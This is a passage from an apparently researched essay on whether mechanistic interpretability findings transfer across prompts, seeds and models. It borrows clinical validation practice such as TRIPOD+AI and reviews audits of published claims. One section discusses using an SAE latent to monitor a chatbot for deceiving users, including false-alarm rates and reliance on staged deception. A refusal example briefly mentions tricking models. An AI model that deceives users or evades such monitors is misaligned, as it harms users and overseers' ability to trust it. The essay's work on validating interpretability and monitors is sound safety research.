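|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| Long | 20% | 70% | 40% |

The success rate in the study is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%. The formula predicts 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55% for users' prompts. If a new test on those prompts also gives 55%, the finding has held up, even though the rate fell by 25 points. If the test gives 35%, the mix of prompts explains 25 points of the fall and something else explains the other 20.

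Reweighting works only if the success rate for each type of prompt is the same in both populations. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. Skills don't affect the outcome, but they are correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers are no older but acquire the skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skills would introduce an error.

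Prompt length could mislead in the same way. Perhaps the number of people in the prompt matters rather than its length, and every long prompt in the study mentioned three people while every short one mentioned two. If users write longer prompts but still mention three people in only 20% of them, as in the study, the true rate is still 80%. The study's data fit both explanations equally well. Unlike an epidemiologist, who can't assign people an age, an interpretability researcher can test which explanation is right by writing long prompts about two people.

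The formula also fails if the intervention changes z. Knocking out the IOI name movers activates backup heads, so a researcher who sorted prompts by the backup heads' activity would need to know how active those heads are on users' prompts after the knockout.

Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in a selection diagram, which shows what causes what and marks every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Researchers who leave out a marker are assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. If every variable is marked, nothing carries over, and researchers have to start again in the new population. Pearl and Bareinboim add that researchers prefer listing threats to a result over stating the assumptions under which it would carry over, because stating them invites criticism.

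For one model with fixed weights, the markers belong only on the prompts. The same intervention on the same prompt has the same effect wherever the prompt comes from, so the formula holds if the researcher has grouped the prompts by everything that changes the effect. In a model trained from another seed, any internal mechanism may differ, so the formula doesn't help.

Knowing what alters the effect is the hard part. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard patching score combines a component's own effect with interactions, meaning how far that effect depends on the state of other components. In the IOI circuit, the interactions hid some components and exaggerated the importance of others. The team suggests measuring interactions as a sign that a conclusion depends on the prompt.

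Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted these tools. A simpler approach is to keep the cases the same, as Zafeiriou and colleagues did with biopsies scanned on three scanners.

### Repetition by outsiders

The IOI circuit comes closest to meeting this norm, since several other teams have tested it, but most of them also changed the method. Similarly, the two studies of dictionary seeds on one Pythia-70M layer used different settings and got very different results. Repeating a study with the same SAE, prompts and code would show how much of such a gap comes from the settings.

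Closed models are a further obstacle because testing a claim about activations requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders normally don't have. Hospitals could test Epic's proprietary sepsis model without that access because they needed only its predictions and their own patients' outcomes.

### Is there a truth to check against?

A clinical model may predict an outcome that researchers can later observe, such as a death in hospital, but diagnoses are less clear-cut. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and agreed unanimously on only 52. Sometimes a better test can settle the diagnosis. In another study, eight radiologists judged from scans whether liver cancer had spread into small blood vessels. When their judgments were checked against tissue samples, their AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. Interpretability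 researchers have no comparable test to settle whether a latent represents legal citations or only certain words that are common in them.

Researchers can measure exactly how much removing a head changes the logit difference, and they can check a claim that a latent detects cribriform glands against pathologists' outlines. But the comparison with medicine fails for claims about which concepts a network represents and uses, because a latent can track the pathologists' labels perfectly without affecting anything the network does. Hu and colleagues point to a parallel in human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but activity in only some of them predicts how people categorise the object.

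Researchers can test interpretability methods against a known answer by using artificial data or networks whose algorithm they wrote themselves. These tests help reject bad methods, but a method that passes them may still fail on a real model, as Nelson and colleagues found.

### One deployed model, or models in general?

Every copy of a deployed model has the same weights, so a claim about that model needs testing on new inputs but not on new model seeds. A sepsis model can also have the same weights at every hospital, but its accuracy depends on how its predictors relate to illness, which varies from place to place. A circuit's effect on the network's own output does not depend on that relationship, so in this respect a claim about a network's internals is easier to validate than a sepsis score. This advantage disappears if the finding links a latent to something outside the network, such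 as a later diagnosis of liver cancer, or when the developer updates the model.

A claim about models in general needs to be tested on new seeds, which is expensive. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) write in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that training a leading language model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so researchers have to approximate the ideal experiment. For example, they can train small models, which gives them control and as many repetitions as their budget allows, but these experiments alone can't show that a result holds at a larger scale.

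Extrapolating from small models to large ones sometimes works. One developer accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power. But the successful predictions are mostly of how well a model predicts text, which improves smoothly with size. Predictions often fail when the training recipe changes, and small models provide no evidence about behaviour that appears only in large ones. Attention heads may be harder to extrapolate than performance, since the middle layers became less stable as models got deeper in Bali and colleagues' experiments.

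The alternative is to compare models that developers have already released, but these differ in many ways at once. For example, König and colleagues note that newer models reach the same test scores with less computing power. Better architectures might explain this, but developers have also been choosing training data that resemble the tests. A circuit that appears only in newer models would be just as hard to explain.

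Trott considers the objection that generalisability is too difficult to study because most models come without alternative seeds. He replies that the question is still important even if it is hard to answer. He also concedes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because developers built most of them for particular research or commercial purposes. Researchers can still use open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and not every study needs both seeds and training checkpoints. Trott also wants many more open models trained under controlled conditions, which would probably require institutions to work together. Rivière and Trott tested generalisability on a small scale, repeating some of their experiments in other seeds of Pythia-14M and all of their analyses in Pythia-410M.

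These replies justify asking the question, but they don't supply the missing sample, and even the best available samples are small. Trott found previous-token heads in all nine seeds of each model size. If such heads formed in only 72% of seeds, all nine seeds in a sample would still have them about 5% of the time. This calculation covers only new seeds of the same model, not models from other companies. Medicine has a milder version of the problem, since the hospitals in validation studies aren't a random sample either.

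Trott also considers whether software could find the circuits in each new model so quickly that nobody would have to generalise from one model to another. This would resemble recurring local validation, where each hospital runs its own tests. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models similar, if only to describe what the software found.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

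Joshi and colleagues think many findings fail to generalise because the evidence supports a different claim from the one researchers make. They want researchers to state an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and to say which explanations the evidence can't tell apart. They give the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

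They sort questions with a hierarchy from Pearl's work, the causal ladder. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusals? | A classifier can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it works against new ways of tricking the model |
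| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked in that run | It would work on other prompts |

None of the three levels of evidence tests whether a finding transfers to new prompts, so a stronger kind of causal evidence doesn't replace external validation.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present, because such claims require a model of what stays fixed when one thing changes. They leave open when patching amounts to a counterfactual test. Their view seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical, which no doctor can do with a patient. The problem remains for questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the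 harm, because many different changes to the activations could count as "recognising the harm".

Patching also relies on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three: that the chosen components cover every causal route, that patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the score reflects the property of interest. The backup heads in IOI show that the second assumption can fail.

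Researchers need to identify a feature more precisely for some uses than for others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual direction. If so, the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in reproducible subspaces might be good enough for steering but not for editing.

Joshi and colleagues also propose using transportability to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will affect. Existing edits often stop working when somebody rephrases the question. Such predictions would be a good test of the causal approach, but they say this kind of forward-looking validation is still to come.

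### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers reply that an interpretability tool doesn't have to represent the model accurately as long as it is useful. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the company's mechanistic interpretability team has moved away from reverse-engineering networks. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger goal. It also recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probing before inventing complex ones. In a companion post, Google DeepMind argues that interpretability can have a large impact without a near-complete understanding of models.

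Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task means little unless it rules out internal mechanisms that would also solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. The X-ray network that partly recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia had such a mechanism. But medicine also gives the pragmatists some support, because doctors can use a prediction model whose weights have no causal meaning if its predictions are accurate for their patients, and tests at other hospitals can expose a shortcut even if nobody can explain the network's internals.

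A tool that researchers judge by usefulness is in effect a prediction model, so the clinical norms apply to it almost unchanged. Imagine that a company uses one SAE latent to flag conversations in which its chatbot deceives someone. The latent doesn't have to reappear in other dictionaries as long as the company keeps the same SAE, and its label could even be wrong. The company would still need to:

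- fix the latent and the alert threshold, then test them on real conversations that it didn't use to choose them;
- compare the latent with something simpler, such as a linear probe;
- report results separately for different languages and topics;
- count false alarms at the real rate of deception;
- repeat the tests whenever it updates the chatbot, because the activations will change.

False alarms could decide whether the tool is usable. If one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, and the latent flags 90% of deceptive conversations and 1% of the rest, only about 8% of its alerts are correct.

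Nobody has a reliable record of when a chatbot was being deceptive, so the lack of an agreed truth is a problem here too. The company would probably have to test the latent on staged examples, which may differ from real ones. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to diverge from the real goal. Keeping some tests that developers never use for tuning would help, but it wouldn't make staged deception representative of real deception.

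When a tool's purpose is to explain, its usefulness also depends on whether its explanations are correct. Google DeepMind, for example, proposes using interpretability to determine rigorously why a model took a harmful action. An explanation that named the wrong cause would fail at that task, even if the same tool predicted the model's behaviour well.

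## What should a report of an interpretability finding contain?

To judge whether a finding is likely to transfer, readers need to know what it covers and how researchers tested it. Clinical prediction research has one checklist for authors, TRIPOD+AI, and another for people who appraise their studies, PROBAST+AI. Interpretability researchers proposed several checklists in 2026, but none has become standard.

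### The two clinical checklists

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what researchers should report when developing or testing a prediction model. The team started with 65 candidate items and asked statisticians, AI researchers, doctors, journal editors, patients and others to rate them in two surveys, which drew 170 and 200 responses. Items normally needed 70% support to go forward. After a final meeting and vote, the list had 27 items, divided into 52 parts.

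Authors must describe the patients and users the model is for, where the development and evaluation data came from, and how the two datasets differ. They must also report performance with confidence intervals and explain whether and how they measured variation between hospitals. But they have to report that variation only if they examined it, so a study that pooled all its hospitals could still comply.

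Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI doesn't measure quality, since a badly designed study can report every item. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging quality. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis. Appraisers answer on a scale from "yes" to "no" or record that there is no information, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool.

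Appraisers of an evaluation judge its risk of bias separately from its applicability. Risk of bias is the potential for systematic error in the estimated performance. Applicability is whether the study fits the appraiser's own question or intended use. A careful test on adults could have a low risk of bias and still not apply to a children's hospital.

Reviewers can appraise a study only if it reports enough detail. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because many of the studies it reviewed lacked the details that the AI version covers. Ratings from the AI version would mostly have measured missing information instead of bias.

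### Do checklists improve reporting?

The most direct evidence is discouraging and comes from *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025), which compared abstracts of AI prediction studies in orthopaedics from the 18 months before and after TRIPOD+AI appeared.

| Reported in the abstract | Before (214 studies) | After (308 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| A performance measure | 96.7% | 98.4% |
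| Numbers of participants and outcome events | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Confidence intervals or similar | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of the changes was statistically significant, and no abstract met all four criteria. The study can't rule out a modest benefit, because the 95% interval for the change in the second row runs from about −1 to +16 percentage points. For the reporting of confidence intervals, the interval runs only from −9 to +5. One person rated all the abstracts, and researchers had probably written many of the later ones before the checklist came out.

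Reviews of full papers also find large gaps in reporting. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that 53 studies reported an average of 34% of the recommended items. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, 28 studies reported an average of 60%. All 28 met the items on titles and objectives, but only five met the item that matters most for transfer, variation in performance.

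Singh cites evidence from other guidelines that reporting improves more when journals require a completed checklist with each submission. None of these studies tested whether better reporting leads to models that work better in new hospitals.

### The items, translated

The table pairs the clinical items relevant to transfer with interpretability equivalents. The equivalents, in the right-hand column, are adaptations that neither clinical team proposed. The description of the PROBAST+AI analysis questions draws on *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*.

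| Clinical item | What it covers | Interpretability equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI 3b | Target population, purpose and users | Model, layer, kinds of input and intended use |
| 5a | Sources of the development and evaluation data | Texts used to train the dictionary, choose the finding and test it |
| 6a | Number and location of centres | Number of dictionary seeds, model seeds and data sources |
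| 12d, 23b | Variation between hospitals | Results for each seed, template and source |
| 12e | Performance measures and reasons for choosing them | Metric, matching rule, cut-offs and chance baseline |
| 16, 20c | Differences between development and evaluation data | Differences in wording, length and topic, and in how common the concept is |
| 18c, 18d | Protocol and registration, or a statement that there was none | Choices the researchers fixed before the test |
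| 22 | The full model, in a form others can run | SAE weights or list of edges, with prompts and code |
| 23a | Performance with confidence intervals, including subgroups | The same, for each type of prompt |
| 26 | Limitations and their effect on generalisability | Known failures, and explanations the evidence leaves open |
| PROBAST+AI, analysis | Data leakage and overfitting | Overlap between selection and test data, and the number of candidates searched |
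| PROBAST+AI, applicability | Fit with the appraiser's intended use | Similarity between the test and the system the reader cares about |

The matching rule and the chance baseline have no real clinical counterpart, because predictors have the same names across hospitals and chance AUC is always 0.5.

### An invented report

The report below is invented, including the model, the hospitals and every number. It shows how short a complete report of one SAE feature can be.

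| Part | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Latent 3,307 is active when a hospital discharge note states a drug dose. This is an association. |
| Scope | One SAE with 16,384 latents, on layer 8 of one language model with 2,048 numbers in its residual stream. English notes about adults. |
| Selection | The best of all 16,384 latents on 5,000 sentences from hospital A. The team fixed the label and threshold before running the tests below. |
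| Dictionary seeds | Ten SAEs, each trained on the same text in a different order. The latent had a match in 8 of the other 9 (95% interval 57 to 98%). |
| Matching rule | One-to-one, with a decoder cosine and an activation similarity of at least 0.7. |
| Chance baseline | The best match among random directions has a cosine of about 0.10. Nine SAEs trained on a copy of the model with random weights contained no match. |
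| Hospital A, new patients | Active in 460 of 500 sentences with a dose: 92% (89 to 94%). |
| Hospital B | Active in 332 of 400 sentences with a dose, or 83% (79 to 86%), and in 30 of 600 without one, or 5% (3.5 to 7%). One sentence per patient. |
| Simple alternative | A text search for a number followed by a unit found 81% of the doses at hospital B, with 2% false alarms. |
| Failure | The latent usually misses doses written in words, such as "two tablets". At hospital B it was active in 9 of 60. |
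| Not tested | Other model seeds, other languages, and whether removing the latent changes the model's output. |
| Access | The SAE and code are public. The notes are confidential. |

The reported failure on doses written in words explains most of the drop from 92% to 83%. Suppose only 15 of the 500 doses at hospital A were in words, and the latent was active in 2 of them. It then detected 94% of the doses written in figures at hospital A (458 of 485) and 95% at hospital B (323 of 340). The latent transferred well, but its label was too broad, and "drug dose written in figures" would be more accurate.

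The report also makes clear that 83% is not a forecast for a third hospital, since two are too few for a prediction interval. It shows that a hospital would have no reason to use the latent to find doses, because the text search did about as well. The latent might still interest someone studying what the model represents.

### What interpretability researchers propose

Several proposals concern the wording of claims. Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to follow five steps:

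1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or an association.
2. If it is about a cause, name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what evidence would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

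They borrow the idea from economics, where authors routinely state such assumptions so that critics can challenge them. They argue that a high faithfulness score isn't a substitute for stating the assumptions, because a circuit can score well even if the model has another route to the answer.

Joshi and colleagues offer a one-page checklist with seven entries to help authors match causal claims to their evidence. For the two entries that directly concern transfer, authors list what they varied to test robustness, such as templates or seeds, and complete the line "This applies to: (and not beyond)". In their example, the claim applies only to English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

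Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, want researchers to report stability routinely. It is one of five dimensions in their evaluation framework, along with faithfulness, completeness, causal validity and usefulness to people. For K runs with different seeds, they define stability as the average agreement over all pairs of runs:

Stability = (1 / K(K − 1)) Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over i ≠ j

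Fᵢ is the set of features or circuits found in run i, and Align is any measure of similarity between two sets. Two papers could use different measures and get very different scores for the same dictionaries, so a report should give the matching rule and the score expected by chance alongside its own score.

They also propose measuring sensitivity to the analyst's settings as the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. The IOI circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, 0.91 and 0.64 with three kinds of replacement activation, so its sensitivity would be 0.32 / 0.84 = 0.38. A drawback is that the gap cannot shrink as researchers try more settings, so a thorough study will tend to look less stable than a superficial one. Reporting every result, or at least the number of settings, would reduce this problem.

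Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could represent "doctor" or "male", and researchers can't distinguish the two by testing on similar text. If it represents "doctor", the model is biased. Testing the model on sentences about male patients or female doctors would show which it represents. Lee and colleagues would also use an interpretation to predict which inputs will make the model fail, before anyone has seen it fail. That would be a demanding test, because researchers can't fit the explanation to failures they haven't observed.

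Lan and colleagues think papers alone can't keep the record up to date. They propose a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, and where guidelines develop from what proves useful. The platform would also track which claims depend on which experiments, so if a replication undermined one result, readers could find the later work that relied on it.

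### Audits of published papers

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, including Wang and colleagues' work on IOI. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. None tested whether its assumptions were false, though three reported partial checks. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify this, and three more partly did so. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, and one person rated all ten.

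Researchers may have considered an issue even if their paper has no section on it. Wang and colleagues, for example, reported backup heads, which are a parallel pathway. Lin and Liu nonetheless write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways.

In a second audit, two raters assessed 30 papers. They again found no dedicated sections, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they could not have found a section in the main text. They counted 19 to 26 papers that substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements. Their agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions was low (kappa = 0.26).

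Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers. They compared the level of causal evidence each method could provide with the level the wording suggested. For example, a paper might show that patching a set of heads changes the output, then call them "the circuit", which suggests there is no other circuit. In 53.5% of claims (95% interval 44 to 63%), the wording could suggest more than the evidence supported.

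Language models made most of these ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set, with some human oversight, and seven models then rated the same claims. The seven models' agreement was 0.66 for the method's level, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the wording's level it was 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6 that the team had set in advance, and all seven gave the same wording rating in only 34% of cases. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction.

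The percentage depends heavily on the procedure:

- Reclassifying 12 claims that counted only because of conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", lowers it to 47%.
- When Opus 4.5 rated the claims again with a fixed prompt, it was 41.9%.
- The raters ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".
- The audit treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, the highest level. The checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, the lowest.

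The last point matters because if researchers read a concept from a model's activations and write that the model "encodes" it, their study would pass the checklist but fail the audit. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. The figure measures what a reader could take from the wording, not whether the findings are right. Neither team counted how many papers used several seeds, gave confidence intervals or tested new data, though those counts would be more informative about transfer.

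### Cost, box-ticking and exploratory work

Barez and colleagues concede that their full evaluation could be too expensive for large studies, and that many thresholds would be arbitrary. Training ten SAEs takes about ten times as much compute as training one. But a study that trains only one can still report "one seed, not tested on new data". Under TRIPOD+AI, similarly, authors who can't supply an item only have to say so. Developers who release SAEs for public use could also train extra seeds once and publish the stability of each latent, so that later users wouldn't have to repeat the training.

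A more serious worry is that authors will treat a checklist as a box-ticking exercise. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and want guidelines to be one consideration among many. Lin and Liu expect some authors to write empty boilerplate and would rely on reviewers to notice it. The clinical record suggests that authors comply most with the easiest items. *Artificial Intelligence in bone Metastases* adds that nobody knows how much weight each TRIPOD item deserves or what total would be acceptable. Interpretability journals and conferences should therefore not add up the items to produce a score. They could also ask for numbers where possible, because it is harder to write "8 of 9 seeds" than "we considered robustness" without doing the work.

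A long checklist could also discourage exploratory work, in which researchers look for patterns before they know what to test. Joshi and colleagues reply that they don't want to raise barriers to publication, and that a narrow claim with clear limits contributes more than a broad one with too little evidence. Lan and colleagues also favour minimal requirements that leave researchers otherwise free.

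Lin and Liu would exempt papers that make no causal claims, so authors could replace "causes" with "is associated with" and still expect readers to draw the causal conclusion. Lin and Liu respond to the objection that formal rules are premature by saying that authors would only be stating assumptions their experiments already need. This is convincing for patching, where researchers know several ways the method can give misleading results, but less convincing for new methods, whose assumptions may become clear only after other people have used them.

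### A minimum for three kinds of claim

The following minimum is an inference from the evidence on seeds, prompts, settings and hospitals. No published guideline sets it, and other thresholds would be defensible.

| | Exploratory | General | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | This latent seems to respond to legal citations | Models of this kind contain heads that copy names | This latent can flag deception by our deployed chatbot |
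| Seeds | Give the number, even if it is one | At least five model seeds, with several dictionary seeds for each if the claim is about SAE features | The deployed model and one fixed tool |
| New data | Say whether there was any | Prompts from a source that played no part in the search | Inputs from real use that played no part in tuning, with intervals |
| Comparison | Number of candidates searched | Chance level, and a model with random weights | The best simple alternative, at the real frequency of the problem |
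| Failures | One example that doesn't fit | Every seed and source where the finding was absent | Misses and false alarms for each type of input |
| Outside check | None | Public code, prompts and weights | A second team repeats the test before anyone relies on it, and again after each update |

A safety-critical claim about one deployed model doesn't require retraining the model with new seeds. If a company gives regulators a circuit as evidence, it should also report how often other defensible analyses lead to the same claim, as Mahale proposes.

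Five model seeds is a compromise between compute and certainty. By the same calculation as for Trott's nine seeds, a head that appears in all five could be missing from 45% of seeds, so authors should write "in all five models" rather than "in every model".

After publication, people often use a finding to support a stronger claim, for example by citing an exploratory result as a general fact or building a monitor on it. Whoever makes the stronger claim should supply the missing evidence, since the original researchers never said they had it.

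Lin and Liu suggest adding their five steps to the submission checklists that large machine-learning conferences already use. It would make sense to add this minimum to those checklists too, since publishing TRIPOD+AI alone changed little in orthopaedics. A conference could also require it in one track first and compare that track's papers with those in other tracks, a comparison that Singh's before-and-after study lacked.
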